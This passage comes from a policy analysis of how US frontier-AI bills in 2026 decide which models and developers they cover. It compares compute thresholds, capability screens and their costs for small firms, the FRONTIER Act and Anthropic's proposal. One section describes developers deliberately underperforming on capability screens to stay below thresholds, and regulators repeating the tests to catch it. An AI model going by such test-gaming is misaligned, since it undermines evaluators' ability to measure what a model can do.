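2. Run a short automatic screen of biology and chemistry questions and small hacking tasks.
3. If the score is below a cut-off set well short of the dangerous level, send the score to the regulator and release the model.
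4. If the score is above the cut-off, arrange a full assessment, with long tests of the model working on its own, specialists trying to get dangerous help from it, and perhaps a laboratory study. Only this result decides whether the duties begin.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) made a recommendation similar to that of Newsom's group, with compute as the first filter and capability evaluations as its complement. A filter at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would exclude V3, R1 and Kimi K2.5 before anyone tested them. A filter at 10^23 would exclude only models that are very cheap to train, so the capability evaluations would decide most cases.

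Finally, an agency can designate models one at a time, as the European Commission can. The developer doesn't have to do anything until the agency contacts it. Sexton wants a federal law that allows designations based on capability, made in coordination with CAISI. Maldonado (2026), in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, wants Congress to have CAISI write the legal definition of the frontier, in consultation with companies, along with a process for updating it regularly. She wants the definition to cover both the current technological frontier and the greatest future risks, but the models that pose those risks may not be the most advanced. The genome-design models Evo and Evo 2 are far from the frontier of general ability, and a model a year behind the leaders may still be able to attack a company's network, so CAISI would have to decide whether to measure general ability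 or risk.

The closest US equivalent to a capability trigger covers only hacking. A White House executive order of 2 June 2026 requires a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* stresses that the framework is voluntary. The label therefore does not by itself require a developer to do anything.

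### Compute lines that move

A cheaper way to keep a threshold current is to tie it to the largest training run so far. For example, the law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. A developer would only have to look up the current figure and compare it with its own total.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how many models the two kinds of threshold would cover. The first forecast's range is a 90% interval, while Epoch's runs from a scenario in which investment stalls to one in which it booms.

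| Line | Source | Period | Median forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 FLOP | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Fixed at 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI | Total by 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |
| A tenth of the largest run | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | New models each year, 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 | Not given here |
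| A tenth of the largest run | Epoch AI | New models in 2030 | 11 | 3–56 |

Forecasts of how many models will cross the fixed compute threshold may be too high. Epoch's median forecast was about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, but CSIS found only three in Epoch's tracker in May 2026. Some of the difference probably comes from closed models whose compute nobody outside the company can estimate. But Epoch counts only notable models and treats V3 and R1 as one, so a law that counted every release separately would cover more.

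A moving threshold solves the problem of over-inclusion, since a regulator could keep up with fifteen new models a year, but it would let more cheap, capable models fall below it. If the largest run is Grok 4's, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25, or about five times V4-Pro's total. In Epoch's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, and the threshold would grow with it. By the slowest estimate quoted earlier, the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At these rates, an ability that takes exactly the threshold amount of compute today would take about a fourteenth of the new threshold a year later.

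The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a Commerce Department official raise its compute and dollar thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

A fixed list of dangerous abilities would also cover more models every year, and many of the added models would come from small firms. This growth would not be a mistake, as covering 235 models above 10^26 FLOP might be, because every covered model would have a dangerous ability. Covering models for an ability would become a mistake only if that ability stopped being dangerous, for example because software makers had fixed the flaws that such models can find. An agency would therefore need the power to remove abilities from the list as well as add them.

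### Objections to measuring capability

Developers can estimate compute before training a model, but they learn what it can do only afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a law can hardly require a firm to handle training data carefully if the firm discovers only after release that the law covers it. But most of the duties that matter for a small firm concern the release itself, and the firm can test the trained model before then. A firm that fine-tunes a known model also starts with a fair idea of what that model can do.

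Security is the exception, since a thief can steal the weights before the developer has test results. Testing partly trained versions gives some warning. Legislators can allow time for paperwork. The FRONTIER Act, for example, gives a developer that newly qualifies as large at least 90 days to publish its framework and hire an auditor. The same grace period would be a bad idea for rules on releasing weights, because a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them.

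A more serious objection is that a test can miss an ability the model has. Kimi K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is:

$$(1 - 0.1)^n$$

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts in a test, and a 4% chance of failing all 30 in a longer one. An attacker with the weights can try hundreds of times. A cheap screen therefore has to use easier tasks than the attacks it is meant to warn about, and set its cut-off low enough that a model approaching the dangerous level already triggers a full assessment. Some harmless models will trigger one too.

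Developers can also make a test miss the capability on purpose. They are tempted to train for high scores on most benchmarks, but here they would gain from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to test lazily. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried about this. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from an earlier AI rule in New York, which companies could avoid by deciding that it did not apply to them.

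A regulator can counter gaming of a capability test by repeating the test. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation, whereas checking training compute may mean monitoring the developer's chips. With open-weight models the regulator doesn't even need the developer's cooperation, so it could check a random sample of screens and impose a heavy fine for a misleading one. Evo 2's developers removed data on dangerous viruses for safety reasons, and if another firm did so just to stay below the threshold, the law would still have achieved its purpose.

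Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve and questions leak. V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored at least 96% on CAISI's three mathematics competitions, so those tests can no longer distinguish the two models. This is a serious problem for a law that measures how far a model is behind the leader. It matters less for a law that lists dangerous abilities, because the regulator only needs to know whether a model has them, and a perfect score shows that it does. Leaked questions are harder to deal with, since a harmless model that has memorised the answers may be flagged as dangerous. CAISI already uses some private tests, and the NSA's process is classified, which should slow the leaks, but someone still has to write new questions regularly.

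In the United States, the law may move more slowly than the tests. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take comments and reply to them, which *Legal Considerations* says can take from several months to several years. White House review of major rules typically adds months. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that courts no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so CAISI or its parent department would need explicit power to define the term. Congress can grant that power and set deadlines for using it. By contrast, a bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which is about as slow as passing another law.

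Rules based on simple quantities have the same problem. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by the number of operations it could theoretically perform per second. According to *Legal Considerations*, the government repeatedly raised the threshold as ordinary computers improved. The measure then became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

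The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods, and that a proposed federal framework would leave CAISI to develop them later with the firms it is measuring. The objection seems right for biology, where the best evidence so far is a trial too small to detect a doubling of the success rate. It is weaker for hacking, because CAISI and AISI have ranked models in a fairly consistent order. A law could start with hacking and add biology when the tests improve, although biology is arguably where the worst harm could occur.

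The remaining objection is that a firm can't know in advance whether the law covers it. The June executive order is an extreme case of this uncertainty. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the NSA's process to work as a classified intelligence function rather than a public rulemaking, though the order lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered. Such a process can work in a voluntary scheme, but in a mandatory one it would leave a start-up's investors guessing about the firm's largest legal cost.

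Publishing everything would remove the uncertainty but let developers train against the questions. A compromise would work like a driving test, where the authority publishes what it examines and what counts as a pass but chooses the route on the day. Legislators could also presume that a model is exempt if its screen score is no higher than that of a model regulators have already assessed and found harmless. *Legal Considerations* describes a related idea, in which models would leave the regulated category once regulators understood them. It is taken from the Toxic Substances Control Act, which restricts chemicals that are not yet on a government list of known ones. Most small firms' models are closely related to models that CAISI has already seen or could examine with little effort.

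### What the tests would cost

Maldonado calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" but doesn't say how high the tax is. The estimates in the next table multiply the amount of work a test would take by assumed prices of 1,000 dollars for a day of staff time (about 250,000 dollars a year, including overheads) and 10 dollars for a million tokens of model output. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

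| Item | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 2,000 science questions and 70 short hacking tasks, five attempts each; 20 staff days | $28,000 |
| Agent evaluations, in which the model works alone on long tasks | 100 runs at $1,000 each; 120 staff days | $220,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 specialists for 20 days at $1,500 a day | $300,000 |
| Laboratory uplift study, which compares novices with and without the model | 150 novices for 20 days at $400 a day; $300,000 for supervision | $1,500,000 |
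| Outside audit, yearly | 4 auditors for 30 days at $2,500 a day | $300,000 |
| Security for the parameters, yearly | 3 full-time specialists; $250,000 for equipment and services | $1,000,000 |
| Framework, reports and legal advice, yearly | 100 staff days; $50,000 in fees | $150,000 |

The screen has 70 hacking tasks, the same number as AISI's set. It uses 800 million tokens, at 10,000 per science answer and 2 million per hacking attempt, which cost 8,000 dollars. The remaining 20,000 dollars pays for an engineer to set up the tests and make sure the model is really trying. The 1,000 dollars per agent run is the only reported price in the table. It is roughly what Epoch found each working Firefox attack cost with GLM-5.3. The laboratory study is about as large as the 2026 trial with 153 novices.

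One screen, all the yearly duties, agent evaluations and red-teaming together cost about 2 million dollars. A laboratory study brings the total to 3.5 million. Security makes up half of the lower total and varies most between firms, because a company that keeps its model on a large cloud provider's servers may get much of its protection as part of the hosting fee.

### Three firms

The first firm has ten people and fine-tunes an open-weight model for its customers. It spends 3 million dollars a year, of which 2.5 million is for staff. The second has 60 people and trains its own model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At V3's rate, the final run costs 8 million dollars. Assuming that experiments cost twice as much as the final run, staff cost 15 million, and data and everything else cost 6 million, the firm spends 45 million a year. Each of these two firms releases one model a year. The third is a large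 laboratory that spends 5 billion dollars and releases ten models a year, and every item costs it ten times as much as it costs the small firms.

| Firm | Screen alone | Full assessment and duties | Same, with a laboratory study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, spending $3 million | $28,000 (0.9%) | $2.0 million (67%) | $3.5 million (117%) |
| 60 people, spending $45 million | $28,000 (0.06%) | $2.0 million (4.4%) | $3.5 million (7.8%) |
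| Large laboratory, spending $5 billion | $280,000 (0.006%) | $20 million (0.4%) | $35 million (0.7%) |

Both small firms could afford the screen even if it cost three times as much, which would be 2.8% of the ten-person firm's spending. A firm that fine-tunes a new version every month would pay more, but after the first time an engineer could probably rerun the tests in two days. Twelve screens would then cost about $138,000, or 4.6% of the ten-person firm's spending. That is noticeable but probably less than the firm pays for one engineer.

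Full assessment would put the ten-person firm out of business, even at half the estimated cost. The 60-person firm could survive it with some difficulty, and a company that trains a model like V3 is much closer to that firm than to the ten-person one. The popular picture of a tiny start-up with a frontier model combines the ten-person firm's budget with the 60-person firm's model. If the large laboratory's models exceed 10^26 FLOP, its extra cost is lower than the table shows, because state law already requires much of this work.

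Without a screen, every developer would have to run the agent evaluations and red-teaming to find out whether the law covered it. That costs 520,000 dollars, or 17% of the ten-person firm's spending. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Fully testing them all at these prices would cost about 168 million dollars. Screening them all would cost 9 million, and if 5% failed the screen, fully testing those 16 models would add 8 million.

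The 5% is a guess. The true share could be much higher for models released by companies that specialise in security, and it would rise as dangerous abilities became cheaper to train. Even at 25%, the two-stage method would cost about 51 million dollars, less than a third of the cost of testing everybody.

The full list of duties may also be excessive for a very small firm. Weil and colleagues recommend tiered requirements, with some reporting but fewer evaluations for smaller entities. If the ten-person firm plans to release the weights anyway, it doesn't need three security specialists to protect them after release. Dropping security and the yearly audit reduces its bill from 2 million to about 700,000 dollars. For an open-weight model, the legislature could reasonably focus on the tests and on whether the firm may publish the weights. That decision is inexpensive to administer, but a refusal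 might put the firm out of business.

### Who could pay

The two-stage method makes costs unpredictable for small firms. A firm with a 5% chance of failing the screen would pay an average of about 100,000 dollars a year for the full assessment and duties, but in any given year it would pay either nothing or 2 million. A firm that fears the larger bill has a strong reason to test lazily, so having someone else fund the second stage would also lead firms to carry out the first more honestly.

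The government is the obvious candidate to pay for testing. A draft House bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Testing the 16 models that failed the screen would use about 8% of one year's funding, or about a third if each needed a laboratory study. The draft also contains a voluntary federal testing programme, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), and Cybersecurity Dive reports plans for testbeds where NIST and the Energy Department would evaluate models with federal laboratories and private partners. CAISI would have many other jobs under the draft, such as licensing auditors and watching foreign competitors, so only part of the money would be available for testing.

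Small firms would also have to wait their turn for free testing. A month's delay hardly matters to a company with several products, but a start-up with one model could run out of money while it waits. It would help to let a firm release its model if CAISI had not objected by a set deadline. This would be safe only if CAISI had enough staff to meet the deadline and officials did not hold back test results, as they reportedly did with R1.

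Developers could also pool the cost of testing. If they paid about 26,000 dollars for each of the 324 models, in addition to the cost of the screen, the pool could cover full testing of the 16 that failed. Large laboratories could easily afford to pay the small firms' share, though small firms might dislike having rivals fund the tests that determine whether they can release a model.

Shared test suites reduce the cost of testing itself. Most of the 120 staff days in the agent evaluations go into building tasks and simulated networks, which need to be built only once. If CAISI supplied them and a firm needed only 20 days to run them, the evaluations would cost 120,000 dollars instead of 220,000. But the more firms hold a copy of the suite, the sooner its questions leak, so it would be better for CAISI to run the tests on its own computers than to send them out.

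The cheapest route for firms that fine-tune is to rely on the base model's assessment. CAISI has already tested V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and published the results. For about 8,000 dollars more, the ten-person firm could run the screen on both the base model and its own version, and it would have no further obligations if its version scored no higher than the base model on any dangerous ability. This fits with Weil and colleagues' view that repetitive paperwork for similar models can be limited to one of them, but that rules against particular dangers may have to extend to models derived by fine-tuning or distillation.

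Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, but Z.ai improved its hacking skills through post-training. A firm that relied on the older model's assessment without rerunning the hacking tasks would have missed the improvement.

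## June to December 2026: the federal bills and the dispute over whom they cover

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. By then two House members had published two texts, three senators had drafted a bill, and Anthropic was circulating its own. Under the House texts and Anthropic's published proposal, who has duties depends on training compute and money, not on what a model can do.

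### The two House texts

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June to get comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft uses California's compute threshold, defining a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

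The draft then applies two revenue tests, both based on the previous calendar year and including affiliates. A company with more than $500 million is a large frontier developer, as in California. A company with $50 million or less is not a frontier developer at all, whatever it has trained. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this lower threshold as one of the draft's important departures from the state laws. It makes the draft more lenient than California's act, which imposes some duties even on a start-up with a very large model and no sales.

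In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. This bill, the FRONTIER Act, has no revenue test for its lowest tier and relies mostly on spending for the others. Its text, as the U.S. House of Representatives prints it, sets three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
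| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion in the past 36 months | A licensed outside body assesses whether its safety measures are adequate |

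Spending of 1 billion dollars over 36 months averages 333 million a year, a third of the figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan gave as an example. The bill recalculates the totals every month, so a fast-growing company would move up a tier much sooner than under California's rule, where the change comes only in the next calendar year. But a company has to meet both the spending and the revenue tests to move up. One that had spent 3 billion dollars of investors' money and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, so the bill only narrows the gap for rich firms without sales.

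Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a handful of companies because it ties coverage to research and development spending. This is true of the two upper tiers, but the lowest tier depends on compute alone and has stricter rules than its Californian equivalent. A small frontier developer would have to report any theft of a frontier model's parameters, even if nobody was hurt, and could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it lasts. Still, few start-ups would be in this tier, because a run of 10^26 FLOP costs more than $100 million at the prices used earlier.

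### A threshold that can only go up

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account improvements in algorithms and chips and changes in the cost of training.

These instructions are sensible, but the Under Secretary has the power to carry out only half of them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the Under Secretary may only raise it. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to amend the act to cover it. The Great American draft writes its figures into the definitions, which give no official the power to change them.

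The states would have little room to fill this gap. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. New York probably could not restore its distillation clause, and California could make little use of its yearly review. Uniform rules are easier for developers, but combined with a threshold that can only rise, they would leave only Congress able to respond to cheaper training.

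### Cheap, distilled and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on DeepSeek for V3, R1 or V4-Pro, because V4-Pro, the largest of them, used about a tenth of the threshold amount of compute. The bill's emergency power would not apply to them either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days, but only if it is a frontier model. The Secretary would therefore have to check the model's compute before considering how dangerous it is.

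Both House texts also count a model as a frontier model only if it was trained on broad data and designed for general use. Evo 2, the DNA model used to help design working viruses, would probably not be covered even if its developers had used a hundred times as much compute.

Neither text's definitions mention distillation. Both count the operations in a model's original training run and in later training by its developer, so they would presumably exclude the compute used to train the teacher model. Maldonado lists other ways to make a small model that retains much of a large one's behaviour, such as quantization (storing the parameters with fewer digits) and pruning (removing some of them). These models raise a different question because they start from the large model's own parameters.

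The FRONTIER Act is less clear about developers who fine-tune other people's models than California's law, which counts only the developer's own operations. The bill's total for a model includes the original run, and it defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a frontier model with enough compute to pass the threshold. If a ten-person firm spends 10^20 operations fine-tuning a model that somebody else trained with 2 × 10^26, the fine-tuned copy seems to count as a frontier model, but it is debatable whether the firm has trained one "using" that much compute. A sentence in the bill could remove the ambiguity, which does little harm for now because the sponsors surely don't want to fine such a firm and the leading open-weight models with published compute estimates are far below 10^26.

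Neither definition depends on a developer's nationality. The FRONTIER Act applies to entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. Z.ai's 2025 revenue alone meets the bill's revenue test for large developers, but its GLM-5.3 model is very probably below the compute threshold. If a later model exceeded that threshold, American courts could do little to a company without American assets, and nothing about copies of the model's weights that people had already downloaded.

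The Great American draft would at least have the government examine such models, because it instructs CAISI to evaluate AI systems developed by foreign competitors and sets no compute threshold. These evaluations would produce information but impose no duties. The draft also lists "model extraction" among the threats for which CAISI should write voluntary security guidelines. It therefore treats distillation as an attack on the owner of the original model and does not regulate the model trained on its outputs.

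### Anthropic's combined test

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June and said it was more confident about some parts than others. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the rules apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, describes both sums as yearly amounts.

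The compute threshold is the European one, a tenth of the one in the House texts. A company can meet the money test through either revenue or research spending, so one with no sales that spends $1.2 billion a year on research would have full duties. The test counts only AI-related revenue, which would exempt a car maker with a tiny AI team. These two features address two of the objections to California's revenue test. But somebody has to decide which revenue is AI-related, which is hard when a company adds AI features to software it already sells.

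The three proposals give considerably different results when applied to DeepSeek and four invented developers. "Light duties" means those of the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. Costs are based on V3's rate per operation or, for the largest model, 2 dollars per chip-hour.

| Developer | Great American draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek**, with V4-Pro (9.7 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training) | None | None | Possibly full duties |
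| **60-person start-up** with $20 million in revenue and a model of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP (about $24 million) | None | None | None |
| **Software company** with $1 billion in AI revenue and the same model | None | None | Full duties |
| **Start-up with no sales** that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has a model of 2 × 10^26 FLOP (about $225 million) | None | Light duties | Full duties |
| **Firm with $1 billion in AI revenue** whose only strong model is a $7 million student of a rival's model | None | None | None |

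Whether Anthropic's test covers DeepSeek depends on V4-Pro's training compute and the company's annual spending, and outsiders know neither. Post-training may have taken V4-Pro above 10^25 FLOP, and SemiAnalysis's estimates of DeepSeek's server spending suggest that the company may have spent more than $1 billion in some years. Anthropic's proposal is the only one of the three that might impose any duties on DeepSeek. But its test was plainly not designed for cheap models, since it exempts the $7 million student model even though the model's owner could easily afford safety testing.

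Amodei seemed to want something broader in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that he called for mandatory safety testing of all models, open and closed, before release. Taken literally, this would cover a ten-person firm's fine-tuned model, which Anthropic's framework exempts on two grounds. He may have meant only models above a certain size, because his point was that open-weight models should not get an exemption. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had called for mandatory testing of "cutting-edge" models the week before.

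### David Sacks and the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a 13 September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could slow down without permission. He wrote that they should stop asking for evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". His argument assumes that models behind the leaders are harmless, but GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability when it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

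Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and Sacks responded the next day. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He thought that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

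If the bill contains the money test from the June framework, the claim about start-ups is wrong for now. The 60-person firm in the table is a larger version of the one whose testing costs were estimated earlier. If it tripled both its experiments and its training run, taking the run to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, its yearly spending would rise from 45 million dollars to about 93 million. That is less than a tenth of the research threshold, and the firm's revenue is a twenty-fifth of the revenue threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported in June that the test would capture a small number of companies.

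It is less certain that the bill contains the money test. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill represents the proposals in its framework, which suggests that it includes the test. But Baker Botts attributes the test to the framework, not to the bill, and CNA does not mention the test. 24/7 Wall St. describes the dispute as if compute were the only test. Without the money test, Sacks would be right that the bill covers small firms. By the earlier estimate, testing and other duties would then cost the 60-person firm roughly $2 million a year, or about 2% of its spending, which is a real burden but unlikely to put the firm out of business.

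Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. Companies grow, as Z.ai has, so a law with fixed dollar amounts covers more of them each year, although most people would no longer call a company with enough AI revenue to be covered a start-up. The bill's coverage would also depend on how it counts the compute used to train a base model. If it counted the original run, as the FRONTIER Act does, a large software company could be covered after cheaply fine-tuning an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Many more companies fine-tune models than train them, so in that case Sacks's warning would apply to a good part of the established software industry.

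Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again asked for federal legislation. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objects that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He also argues that the rules might help the largest laboratories, because richer companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals. EconoTimes does not mention the money test either, though the test is meant to prevent this.

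The hundredfold gap in compute is correct if the leading models do take 10^27 FLOP, but it exaggerates the difference in ability. V4-Pro used almost exactly the 10^25 FLOP that Anthropic proposes as a threshold, and CAISI judged it about eight months behind the leading models. A 10^26 threshold would exclude every model of that kind. Sacks could fairly answer that a 10^25 threshold also covers unremarkable models. Anthropic's proposal addresses this by exempting poorer developers, not by testing which models are dangerous.

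Anthropic has not really answered him on scope. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, replied to critics of the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted on thezvi. He named four main criticisms:

- the bill would override state laws;
- the government would find it too hard to block a dangerous model;
- the definition of catastrophic harm, 1 billion dollars in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, was too high;
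- the draft did not take enough account of the summer's security incidents.

His list omits the compute threshold, probably because the loudest complaints came from people who wanted a stronger bill. Repeating the money test would have been a simple reply to Sacks and would have shown whether the draft contained it.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* makes nearly the opposite complaint about the framework. It accepts that the thresholds spare small laboratories, but objects that they create a "permissioned frontier", where a company needs the kind of safety apparatus that incumbents already have. Cost is a weak argument at this size, because an apparatus costing 2 million dollars would take 0.2% of a 1 billion dollar research budget, and even one costing ten times as much would take 2%. Delay is a better argument, because a challenger with a single model would lose more from a court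 order or a slow evaluation than a company with ten.

### Where the proposals stood in early December

The Great American draft remained a draft, but its frontier section was now in the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the act's sponsors. The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan showed no further action as of early September. Congress was out of session from October until after the midterm elections.

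In October, The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. The report does not specify whether the bill's coverage depends on compute, revenue or ability, or how the bill would treat small developers.

Anthropic's bill was still an early private draft on 5 November, according to Baker Botts. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported on 20 October that the company had promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Amodei's proposals of 30 November go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He wants mandatory tests of the most advanced models by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and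 federal rules that set a minimum which states may exceed. Under such a law, unlike under the FRONTIER Act, a state could still extend its rules to cheaper models.

For distilled and Chinese models he relies mainly on other tools. He asks for stronger measures against distillation, a block on shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and an end to remote access from China to data centres. These measures would make it harder for a follower to build a capable model, but they would not require anyone to test a finished one.

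The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.
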